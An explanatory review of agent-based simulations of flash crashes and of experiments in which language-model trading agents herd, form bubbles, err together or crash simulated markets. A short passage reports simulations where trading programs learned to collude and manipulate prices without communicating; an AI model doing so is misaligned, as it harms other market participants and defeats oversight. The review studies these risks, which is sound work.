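In an agent-based model, artificial traders follow programmed rules and trade with one another, and their orders determine the price. Researchers can remove one kind of trader or change a limit and see whether a simulated crash still happens, which they can't do with a real crash. Most of these models use simple, fixed rules. Together, the models describe four ways in which fast trading can turn a modest fall into a crash, all of which can occur while every program works as designed.

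### Selling triggered by falling prices

Some traders sell because the price has dropped. Stop-loss orders do this, and so do trend-following programs and dealers who hedge options. Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018), in *The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England staff paper, represent all of them with one "momentum trader", whose order size is

d = ω × (price change over about ten seconds, as a proportion) × (1 − (I/L)⁴)

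Here ω is the trader's sensitivity to price changes, I is its current holding and L is the most it will hold. In the model, ω is 100,000 and L is 300 units. A trader that holds nothing therefore sells 100 units, a third of its limit, if the price falls by 0.1%.

Such rules make sense for the people who use them. A stop-loss order caps its owner's loss, and hedging keeps a dealer's exposure steady. But each sale also pushes the price down a little, which can trigger somebody else's rule. Suppose a fall of 1% triggers sales that lower the price by a further g%. That second fall triggers sales worth another g²%, and so on. The total is

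1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

| g | Fall after 20 rounds | Eventual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 8.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | no limit |

The twenty rounds, including the initial fall, take twenty minutes at one round a minute but two seconds at ten rounds a second. Speed does not change the total fall in this calculation, but it gives a buyer from outside the loop less time to interrupt the fall. An investor who looks at the market every 30 seconds could step in before the slow version has completed its second round, but would find the fast version already down by almost the full 10%.

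Unlike the sum, a real price fall has a limit, because the price cannot drop below zero and sellers eventually run out of things to sell. Also, g is not usually close to 1. The equivalent figure for forced selling on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid in October 2025 was only 0.1 to 0.2. Something else usually has to raise g before price-triggered selling can cause a crash by itself.

### Market makers who reach their limits

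A market maker that buys from everyone who wants to sell will build up a large position in a falling asset, so firms set an inventory limit. In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024), simulated market makers quote on both sides until they reach this limit. A market maker that reaches it cancels its quotes, sells at whatever price it can get until its position is close to zero, then stays out of the market for 20 minutes.

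A limit of this kind is ordinary risk management, but it works badly when many firms reach their limits together. For example, ten market makers that will each hold up to 1,000 contracts can hold 10,000 between them. If one of them buys 1,000 contracts from an outside seller, the group has room for 9,000 more. If that firm then sells its contracts to the other nine and withdraws, the remaining firms have room for only 8,000 more, although nobody outside the group has sold anything further. The same thing happens each time another firm sells its contracts to the rest and leaves, as in the "hot potato" trading of May 2010, until somebody outside the group is willing to keep the contracts.

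### Withdrawal when risk rises

Market makers can also leave the market long before they reach a position limit. In the model by Kårvik and colleagues, market makers treat a burst of selling as a sign that someone knows more about the asset's value than they do. They lower their prices, widen their spreads as volatility rises and offer smaller amounts after large price changes.

Their losses add to the effect. The fast market maker in this model offers 12% of its capital each period, which includes gains and losses on whatever it holds. It starts with 10,000 units of capital, so it offers 1,200. If falling prices cost it a quarter of its capital, it offers 900, and the next sale moves the price further. This is a liquidity spiral, in which losses reduce liquidity and the thinner market causes more losses.

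One market maker's withdrawal can also trigger others. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) gives each market maker its own volatility threshold, so they leave one by one as volatility rises. Suppose five market makers each supply a fifth of the bids. When the first leaves, a given sale moves the price about 25% further, which may be enough to push volatility past the next threshold. Once four have left, the same sale moves the price five times as far as it did at the start.

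Each firm has good reason to leave the market. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk simulated a market maker that lost heavily in the 2025 crypto crash. They write that a market maker that fails to widen its spread in such conditions is, in effect, subsidising better-informed traders.

Withdrawal is also the most plausible cause of a rise in g, which depends on how much people sell after a 1% fall and how far each sale moves the price. If half the bids disappear, the same sales move the price roughly twice as far, so g might rise from 0.45 to 0.9. The eventual fall then grows from 1.8% to 10%, even though sellers follow the same rules.

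### Many traders acting on the same signal

Enough traders wanting to sell at the same moment can cause a crash without a chain reaction. Suppose 20 funds each hold 1,000 contracts, and each has found from tests on past prices that selling is profitable when the price drops below its 50-day average. If the market has bids for 15,000 contracts, any one fund can easily sell its 1,000, but the 20 funds cannot sell all 20,000 at once. No fund could have learned this from its own test, because a test on past prices does not include the other 19 funds' future orders.

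Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011), in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference*, summarise their earlier simulation of a market where trend-followers traded alongside investors who bought and sold at random. Once the share of trend-followers passed a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80% of participants, orders gathered on one side of the market and prices became erratic.

Fast traders can synchronise without using the same code. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) models slow traders that act at regular times and fast traders that act whenever the price has moved. The same price movement therefore activates many fast traders at once. Crashes occur in the model because these traders widen the bid-ask spread and concentrate their orders on the selling side.

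Foresight's *Crashes and high frequency trading*, a 2011 review that Sornette and von der Becke wrote for the British government, distinguishes two kinds of crash. Thinly traded shares can crash because there are too few buyers, while a big market can crash, as in 2010, because enough traders move the same way to overwhelm it. They argue that faster technology doesn't protect a market if it lets everyone follow the same trend sooner. They also consider flash crashes a faster version of older crashes. Shares crashed in 1987, long before high-frequency trading, and Haldane attributes that crash partly to the same disappearance of liquidity, amplified by algorithms.

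### Simulating 6 May 2010

*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) presents an early simulation of the 2010 crash. The simulated traders follow no strategy and differ mainly in how fast they send orders and where in the order book they place them. According to Gao and colleagues, the model reproduced only the rough shape of the price fall.

Gao and colleagues' own model is more detailed. It advances in steps of a tenth of a second and has 140 traders:

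- 20 market makers with inventory limits, who can act in every step.
- 30 fundamental traders, who buy when the price is below their estimate of the contract's value and sell when it is above. Each can act only once every ten seconds.
- 60 momentum traders, half of whom follow longer trends and half the last few price changes.
- 30 noise traders, who buy and sell at random.

The researchers calibrated the model by adjusting seven settings until its prices resembled real E-mini prices in four respects: how often extreme changes occurred, how volatile prices were, how each change related to earlier ones, and how much large changes clustered. For 6 May they used only the morning's data, so that the crash could not affect the fit. They then added a program like the mutual fund company's, which from 2:30 p.m. sold 9% of the previous minute's volume until it had sold 120,000 contracts.

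In the run they describe, market makers bought most of these contracts for almost 11 minutes, while the price slipped by 2.6%. At 2:40:50 many of them reached their limits and started selling to those still quoting, who soon reached their own limits. The price fell by more than 4% in the next 90 seconds, and for part of that time there were no bids. The price recovered once it was low enough for the fundamental traders to buy more than the program was selling, although the program kept selling until about 2:47.

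The simulated sequence is close to the official account, which shows that inventory limits and a large, price-insensitive sale can together produce such a crash. It is weaker evidence that they did so in 2010, because the researchers tuned the seller, the inventory limit and the speed of the fundamental traders to obtain a realistic crash, and the resulting numbers are far from the real ones. The simulated program sells 120,000 contracts, compared with 75,000 in the real sale. Each simulated market maker may hold up to 7,000 contracts, more than all the real intermediaries together held at any time that day. The paper also states that the other settings kept their calibrated values for 6 May, but all seven values it lists for the crash simulation differ from its reported calibration results. It is therefore unclear how much the morning's data constrained the simulation of the afternoon.

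The simulated price also recovers without the five-second trading pause that preceded the real recovery. This does not show that the pause was unnecessary, because the model guarantees a recovery. Its fundamental traders always have an estimate of the contract's value and never doubt it, whereas many people on the afternoon of the real crash saw bargains and did not trust them. Part of the simulated traders' demand also rises with the cube of the gap between value and price, so it grows eightfold when the gap doubles.

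### What had to be present for a crash

Gao and colleagues reran the crash many times, changing one condition at a time. They also simulated mini flash crashes by removing the large seller, cutting the number of market makers to five and adding two traders who occasionally send a burst of orders in one direction.

| Change | Effect on the large crash | Effect on mini crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher inventory limits | Deeper up to about 8,000 contracts each, then shallower | Fewer; depth first rises, then falls |
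| Fundamental traders act more often | Shallower | No clear effect |
| Program sells a larger share of volume | Deeper up to about 5%, then little change | Not applicable |

Inventory limits have this hump-shaped effect because a higher limit lets a market maker absorb more sales but also leaves it with more to sell if it reaches the limit. The second effect is stronger at low limits. Above about 8,000 contracts, fewer market makers reach their limit, and with no limits there would be no crash.

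Gao and colleagues believe that real firms are on the rising part of the curve, and they suggest that regulators could restrict high-frequency traders' inventories. In their simulations, however, lower limits made mini crashes more frequent, so a cap might make large crashes shallower but small ones more common. *Rock around the Clock* describes a similar trade-off, in which faster cancellation of orders makes crashes more common but shorter. The simulated limits are so much larger than real positions that regulators cannot base an actual rule on the figure of 8,000.

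Lee and colleagues tested position limits in a different simulation, in which three shares each trade on two exchanges. Limiting each trader's total position made prices swing more violently, but this result deserves little weight because they report only one 15-minute run for each set of rules. Chance clearly plays a large part, since one share in the base run lost 98% of its value from peak to trough while another lost 2%.

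The result most relevant to speed is in the table's second row, where the large crash shrank to a small disturbance when fundamental traders could act as often as market makers. Kårvik and colleagues reached the same conclusion by introducing a speed difference rather than removing one. They fitted a model market of five traders, all trading at similar speeds, to sterling–dollar prices from the week of the 2016 crash. Prices were stable, even though the momentum trader and the market makers already followed rules that can amplify a fall. When they made the momentum trader and one of the two market makers faster, without changing their rules, flash crashes appeared, and there were more of them the faster these two traded.

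The largest crashes happened only when momentum traders and market makers were both fast. If only the momentum traders were fast, the market makers kept supplying bids, and if only the market makers were fast, nobody sold heavily as they withdrew. A large initial order was not enough either if slower buyers had time to respond. Pace matters in a similar way in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), where the simulated price falls by 2.6% when someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes but by 9.2% when someone sells 220,000 over five.

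These results suggest that the danger lies in the difference in speed between traders who amplify a fall and those who would buy into it. An experiment by Lee and colleagues seems to contradict this, because replacing continuous trading with periodic auctions removed the advantage of being fast but brought no obvious improvement. However, half the main traders in their simulation follow trends, and none of them is a slow investor with a view of what a share is worth, so the auctions could not help by giving such investors time to buy.

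### What the simulations cannot prove

Researchers can programme simulated market makers to withdraw when volatility rises, then test whether this rule, combined with others, is enough to cause a crash. The outcome is often hard to predict. The simulation does not show whether real firms follow the rule, because the researchers assumed it.

Different rules can produce similar price paths, so a realistic path does not show which mechanism caused a crash. Gao and colleagues obtain a crash from inventory limits, Kårvik and colleagues from market makers' fear of better-informed traders, and Lee and colleagues from trend-following combined with exchanges that slow down at different times. Researchers need records of positions and cancelled orders to choose between these explanations. The account data from 2010 support the inventory explanation, but they do not include the cancellations needed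 to assess liquidity withdrawal. Simulators can help to separate the mechanisms. *CrashGym* (2026), for example, can switch on forced selling and liquidity withdrawal separately or together.

The simulated traders' rules also stay the same whatever happens. Kårvik and colleagues acknowledge that real traders would adapt to new regulations, so a policy that works in the model may fail in practice. Traders may also change strategy during a crash. If investors who normally buy cheap assets started following the trend, the fall would be deeper and the recovery slower. The Foresight review predicts that firms will develop algorithms designed to profit from market stress, which could supply bids or add to the selling. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) accept that using traders without strategies limits how realistic a simulation can be.

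The model by Gao and colleagues is also limited because it simulates only the E-mini. It therefore lacks the arbitrageurs who bought many of the contracts in 2010 and passed the selling on to the share market.

Kårvik and colleagues call their evidence tentative on the central question of whether the growth of high-frequency trading has made flash crashes more common. That seems right, because their result gives a reason to expect more crashes if fast traders become even faster relative to slow ones, but it doesn't show how many real crashes happened for this reason.

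### Whether flash crashes threaten the financial system

The best argument against treating flash crashes as a systemic risk is that prices recover. Someone who held US shares from 2:30 to 3:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010 lost little in the crash itself. In 2018, after the crashes in US shares, US government bonds and sterling, Kårvik and colleagues noted that such episodes had been short-lived and had no immediate consequences for financial stability.

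However, a recovery helps only those who did not have to sell, and borrowers may be forced to. A fund might have $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, all invested in shares, and a lender that allows it to borrow at most nine times its own money. If the shares fall by 6%, they are worth $94 million and the fund has $4 million of its own left. It may now borrow only $36 million, so the lender issues a margin call, which requires the fund to add money or reduce its loan. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell $54 million of shares to repay part of the loan. When prices return to their earlier level a few minutes later, its remaining shares are worth about $42.6 million and it still owes $36 million, so it has permanently lost about a third of its own money.

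Many lenders and clearing houses (the companies that guarantee trades) calculate margin at set times, so a crash that ends before the next calculation triggers no margin calls. Crypto exchanges calculate it continuously, which is why they liquidated so many positions in the crash of October 2025 before prices could recover. Faster margin calls protect lenders but leave borrowers more exposed to brief, false prices.

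For the same reason, a crash just before the close would be more dangerous than one in mid-afternoon. In 2010 the E-mini reached its low about 75 minutes before US share trading ended. Had the low come at 3:59 p.m., closing prices might have been several per cent too low, and those prices determine what investors receive when they leave a fund, what many derivatives pay and how much margin borrowers owe overnight. The damage would depend on how much borrowers owed and whether exchanges corrected the prices in time.

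Forced sales can also spread a crash to assets that had nothing to do with it. A fund that must raise cash quickly may sell whatever it can, at whatever price it can get, which economists call a fire sale. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models this by linking funds that own several assets to simulated order books of the kind Paddrik and colleagues developed. According to Gao and colleagues' summary of a later version, contagion depends on how funds diversify, how trading algorithms behave and how the network connects funds and assets. Diversification makes an individual fund safer, but it also lets a crash in one asset spread to others. A model can show how this might happen but not how likely it is in a real crash, because that depends on who owns what and how much they have borrowed on the day.

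A trading firm might fail before prices recover. Knight Capital lost $460 million in less than an hour in 2012, although its own error caused the loss. If a large market maker failed, its trading partners could suffer losses and the market would have fewer bids the next day. The Foresight review considers liquidity less reliable when a handful of firms provide it, and gives the example of 15 out of some 12,000 participants providing 30% of it.

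The slowest route is a loss of confidence. Kårvik and colleagues suggest that investors who no longer trust market prices might invest less, particularly if crashes became more frequent or lasted longer. Haldane thought the 2010 crash was a potential systemic issue less because of the crash itself than because its cause was uncertain, so regulators could not tell whether it would happen again. Lee and colleagues point out that by cancelling trades after the 2010 crash, exchanges gave market makers, whose buying might stop another crash, a reason to hesitate. A firm that buys at a very low price and quickly sells at a higher one could have its purchase cancelled but not its sale, and would then owe shares it no longer has.

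On this evidence, a flash crash becomes systemic only if it hits heavily indebted investors or a weak trading firm before prices recover, or if such crashes happen often enough to change how people invest. Outside crypto markets, the largest crashes so far have not met either condition, but there have been only a few, and the time of day helped keep the 2010 crash from becoming systemic.

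## Experiments with AI trading agents

Most market simulations have to assume how traders behave, but researchers can test AI trading agents directly. They can show a language model a falling price, record whether it sells, and then put hundreds of agents with the same responses into one simulated market. They can also let a learning program find its own strategy. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments language models trade more steadily than people, but in others a few hundred of them turn a small price drop into a crash.

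### Who lets AI agents trade

Large institutions mostly keep AI agents from making final decisions. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide on trades, according to 凤凰网. In the Bank of England's October 2026 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), only 2% of firms gave agents a high degree of autonomy. Only 24% said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. A firm that knows so little about its suppliers' systems may not know whether its competitors depend on the same model.

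Small investors have gone further. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by AI agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. Most of them were probably asking for advice, since only 22% used the tools to help with decisions about their portfolio.

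Officials at the Bank of England worry mostly about what agents might do together. In June 2026 the deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank has also looked at kill switches for trading (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that agents might collude and could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

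### Following the crowd

Herding means ignoring one's own information to follow other investors. To test language models for herding, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a laboratory experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade one after another. Each receives a private signal about whether an asset's value is high or low, and can see what earlier participants did.

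Herding is sometimes sensible. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, and two participants have already bought because their signals were good. A third with a bad signal should still put the chance of a high value at 70%, because the bad signal cancels only one of the good ones. If the price is fixed halfway between the two values, the third should buy. But if the price has risen to reflect the first two purchases, it implies a chance of about 84%, and the third should sell.

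Hansen and Lee gave four models instructions that mirrored those given to the professionals, and averaged the models' results. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

| Share of decisions | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rational use of the private signal | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Trading on others' actions instead of the signal | 0–9% | about 20% |

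When the models did ignore their signal, they traded against the crowd. They also relied too heavily on the signal, missing some cases where following others would have been profitable. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed others more often when it was profitable, but were still reluctant to do so.

Reversing the usual colours of the signals had a much larger effect. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad news, the models made very few rational decisions. Using green for good news and red for bad news made little difference compared with the original neutral colours. A trading firm therefore cannot assume that a model that passed such a test will behave the same way when its data are presented differently.

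Hansen and Lee did not aim to model a realistic market, and they set aside the risk that many firms might use the same model, which limits how far their result applies to crashes. Agents that trust their own information steady a market only if that information differs. If they all receive the same alarming report, they will sell together even if each ignores what the others do.

### Bubbles and unstable prices

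Markets in which language models trade can also avoid the price bubbles that people tend to create in laboratory experiments. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that most models kept prices close to the asset's fundamental value. The models' final portfolios were more alike than people's.

A wider range of models gives a less reassuring picture. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six participants forecast the next price for 50 periods. The forecasts set the current price:

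price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so a shared forecast nearly comes true even when it is far from the fundamental value. Participants earn more for accurate forecasts, and they know the average dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

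Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Bubbles had formed in five of six markets with human participants.

| Behaviour in markets with six copies of one model | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubbles in every run | o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubbles in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubbles, but mostly biased forecasts | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 |
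| Prices at or very close to 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash |

The researchers think bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend but not to work out the fundamental value. In one direct test, Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with its reasoning mode on but not with it off, which supports the first half of this explanation.

Saxena and colleagues put two of the three steady models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, each into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend when their forecasts earned too little. Gemini-3-Flash modelled the other participants' forecasts and earned 536 points a period, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Compared with a market of six Qwen agents, Gemini-3-Flash made the bubbles sharper and GPT-5 Mini made them slower to form. About half of 50 runs with six different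 models produced a bubble, although only two of those models formed bubbles on their own.

In Gao and colleagues' simulation of the 2010 crash, the market recovered because some traders always bought when the price fell below the fundamental value. AI agents' behaviour among copies of themselves is poor evidence that they would do the same, because the better forecasters in the experiment above stopped trading on fundamental value once doing so was no longer profitable.

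The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about trading. First, participants forecast prices but never place orders, so nobody can withdraw liquidity. Second, Gemini-3-Flash's responses sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in the instructions, so its perfect forecasts of 60 may partly reflect memory of a published experiment.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested three populations of models from two providers in a double auction, a setting closer to an exchange. Buyers and sellers in a double auction post prices until they trade. When people trade this way, prices usually settle near the level where supply equals demand. Prices did not fully settle in any of the model populations, and they stayed more scattered than in human markets in every round. The steadiness that other studies found therefore does not extend to every kind of market.

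### Staying or leaving

Crashes deepen when market makers leave, and each has more reason to leave if the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, studied a similar dilemma for mutual fund investors. Investors who withdraw early can force the fund to sell assets cheaply, which leaves less for those who stay. Everyone should stay if the fund's investments are sound and leave if they are poor. When the investments are somewhere in between, each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

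The study compares language models with Q-learning, a method already common in algorithmic trading. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action, adjusts it after every result, and mostly picks the action with the highest score. In the uncertain middle range, the Q-learning investors all learned to switch from staying to leaving at the same point. The language models made different predictions about one another, so some left and some stayed.

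The order reversed when the fund's investment could fail outright. This risk should not have mattered, because the average return was unchanged. The language models' behaviour hardly changed, but the Q-learning investors left far too often. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops a learner from trying again.

For example, suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times out of five and otherwise nothing, an average of 1.2. A program has correctly scored staying at 1.2, and it moves a score halfway towards each new result. A single failure cuts the score for staying to 0.6. Leaving now looks better, so the program always leaves and never gets the results that would correct its score for staying.

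A market-making program that learned this way could stop quoting after one crash and return too late, or not at all. This is an inference from a simplified fund, and the researchers did not test it in an order book. Firms can also force a program to keep exploring, or limit how much one result changes its scores.

Giving each language model a slightly different private signal about the fund's investments helped the models form similar expectations and withdraw close to the point that theory predicts. Varying the information that agents receive therefore does not always make their actions more varied.

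Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading programs learned to collude and earned more than competition would allow. 凤凰网 reports a Wharton School simulation in which programs that never communicated gradually came to manipulate prices by responding to one another. Neither account links collusion to flash crashes, so Hall's warnings about collusion and about volatility rest on different evidence. Collusion is also easy to misdiagnose because language models may miss the competitive price without colluding, as *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* points out.

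### Capable models make similar mistakes

If agents make unrelated mistakes, most of the resulting trades cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far this holds for language models. They divided each model's order into a response to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. If N agents have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average remainder is

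(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents join the market, but the second does not depend on N.

Seven models responded to 64 market situations, five times each. The variance for one model was 0.021 and the covariance between models was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about one half. With ten unrelated agents, the variance of their average would fall to 0.0021. With ten agents as similar as these models, it would fall only to about 0.011, and with a million it would still be 0.010.

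The remainders were more alike when both models in a pair scored higher on general tests of ability. Coming from the same company had no detectable effect. If these findings hold, trading agents could err together even in a market where every firm buys from a different supplier, and the problem would grow as models improve.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the statistics. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The situations also varied in recent price trends and analysts' opinions. Sensible responses to these count as part of the remainder, so some of the similarity among strong models may be shared good judgement.

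Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with language models and traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the signal of that value was accurate, prices followed the value more closely as language models replaced random traders. When every trader was a language model, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which responded most strongly to mispricing, and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the most cautious.

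In a further test, every agent read the same commentary, which claimed that the signal was 25–30% too high. The average gap between the price and the true value rose to between five and seven times its level in a market with only random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. Each extra agent made the mispricing worse because all the agents had read the same false claim.

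Random traders are a weak baseline for the first test, since almost anyone who knows an asset's value will price it better than chance. The second test is harsher than real trading, because real commentary seldom agrees so completely. Together, the tests show that the agents' tendency to act alike can steady prices or distort them, depending on whether the information they share is true.

### Hundreds of agents in one market

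*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* is the experiment most directly relevant to flash crashes. It first measures how language models trade, then simulates hundreds of agents that respond the same way. Researchers showed gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash 108 market situations, three times each. In every situation, the model owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold.

After one unconfirmed report of bad news, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without news, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

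Each simulated agent decides once every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular academic design with several language-model roles, took to reach a decision. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so value traders buy as fast as it sells once the price reaches $97.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%, close to the 2.5% calculated by hand.

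Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares in total, but after the bad news they sell within a single four-minute cycle, at up to 500 shares a second. By the same arithmetic, this should lower the price by about $6.25. In the simulations, the price fell by 9.6% on average. Most of the difference probably arises because each agent sells everything in one order. This raises volatility, which makes the next sale move the price further in this market.

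The researchers counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the bad news caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. The researchers also tested a larger sale by a trader other than the agents, similar to the sale in 2010. The tested sale lowered the price by 9.2% even without agents.

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a crash after bad news | Average fall in the 2010-sized crash |
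|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

Agents could also turn a harmless sale into a crash without any news. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fall grew from 2.6% to 6.7%. Luna agents had no effect on either sale because they did not trade on price alone, so the choice of model mattered here, unlike after bad news.

Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run. That is about 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported, although those accounts would all have to trade the same share on the same model's decisions.

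Crashes also depended on the agents' timing. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after bad news in 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Real agents do not share a clock, so the lower thresholds found with a shared clock are probably too pessimistic.

The researchers tried several safeguards with 400 agents:

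- A hard limit stopped any agent that had lost 3% of a full position from trading, and capped each position at 300 shares. The 2010-sized crash returned to 9.2%. Raising the cap to 600 shares made almost no difference with Gemini agents, so the loss limit probably did most of the work.
- An automatic freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. It cut the average fall after bad news from about 9.6% to 1.1%. In calm conditions it halted DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times an hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times.
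- A stop-loss order sold each position once it had lost 3%. This turned 400 of 450 shocks into a fall of more than half, as each wave of sales triggered the next.
- Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the US rule that pauses a share whose price stays at the edge of a moving band, never paused trading in 300 runs with bad news. The sales took minutes, and the band moved down with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, LULD did pause trading and reduced the fall with DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

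The contrast between the loss limit and the stop-loss is the most useful of these results for designers. Both protect an individual investor at the same 3% threshold, but the loss limit removes a seller from the falling market, while the stop-loss adds one.

The exact thresholds are less reliable. Value traders in this market always know what the share is worth, which makes recovery too easy. The agents' responses are also drawn from only nine answers in each situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The result for bad news is more reliable. With 200 agents and live calls to Luna, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the recorded answers.

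### Many clients with the same risk rule

Kohli studied a slower danger, in which apps manage portfolios for many clients who all have automatic protection against losses. The simulated agents follow rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions partly on the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured. Each agent forms opinions about 20 large US companies. A separate daily risk check reduces some clients' holdings when volatility rises or when they have lost more than 15%.

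When agents held 1% of the market, their trading lowered the share index by at least 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure rose to 1.41% when they held 5% of the market and 2.16% when they held 15%. Overall volatility barely changed, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have missed the problem.

Replacing one dominant model provider with ten equal ones did not reduce these falls. An agent that rates one company above another moves money between their shares, but a risk check makes it sell all its shares. Giving clients different risk settings reduced the falls by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both measures with a limit on agents' daily trading reduced the falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

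This seems to contradict Ross and colleagues, who treat similar models as the main danger. The findings differ partly because their market has only one asset, so agents with a shared opinion have nothing else to buy. Kohli also found that one provider's error does more damage when more agents rely on that provider. A mistaken pessimistic view lowered the index by 1.05% if the provider served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% if it served 10%. Diversity gave no protection when the same error reached every provider.

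Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points, but made the low points of 2008 and 2022 slightly shallower because they had sold early and were already buying again. These results are illustrations, since no data yet exist on how such agents trade at scale. The model has no arbitrageurs who might buy from the agents or sell ahead of them. It also advances one day at a time, so it can produce the heavy selling that might start a flash crash but not the crash itself.

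### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks the researchers chose.

| Experiment | What each agent decides | What the agents know | Do their decisions move the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Whether to trade, one after another | Private signals and past trades | Only through a pricing rule |
| Saxena and colleagues | A price forecast | The same price history | Yes, forecasts set it |
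| Anand and colleagues | Whether to leave a fund | The same facts or private signals | No trading, but withdrawals hurt those who stay |
| Ross and colleagues | How much to buy or sell | The same commentary | Yes |
| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | Whether to sell 300 shares | The same news and prices | Yes, more when volatility is high |
| Kohli | A whole portfolio | The same data and risk models | Yes |

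Hansen and Lee's reassuring result on herding is compatible with the crashes in other experiments. They tested whether an agent copies other traders when agents have different information. Most of the crashes occurred in experiments where agents had the same information and each sale changed the price that the next agent saw. Agents that respond to the same report can act alike without copying one another.

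The results of these experiments depend on the prompt as well as the model. In a variation of the crash experiment, researchers told the agents to act for five kinds of investor, such as a long-term saver or a day trader. This reduced how often 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market after bad news from 92% of runs to 4%. But some of the investors followed trends, and this caused Luna agents, which had previously ignored prices, to deepen the 2010-sized crash.

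AI agents plausibly make fast crashes more likely if many of them hold the same asset, receive the same information and can sell everything at once. The experiments show that this combination is sufficient in simple markets, but not how common it is in real ones. The survey figures suggest that it is still rare at large institutions, but less is known about small investors' accounts.

### Slow decisions, fast coordination

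A language-model agent is far slower than a high-frequency trader. An agent that takes four minutes to decide needs about 24 million times as long as an exchange that executes an order in 10 microseconds. It could not have joined the "hot potato" trading of May 2010, which took seconds, and it cannot trade against a quote that disappears within 100 milliseconds.

Four minutes is still short for people who have to agree on something. The trader at Citigroup took about 11 minutes to notice a mistyped order, even though all the relevant information was inside one bank. Hundreds of agents that read the same report can all sell within one decision cycle without communicating. Their owners would have to notice the sales, work out that other investors' agents were selling too, and find out how to stop them.

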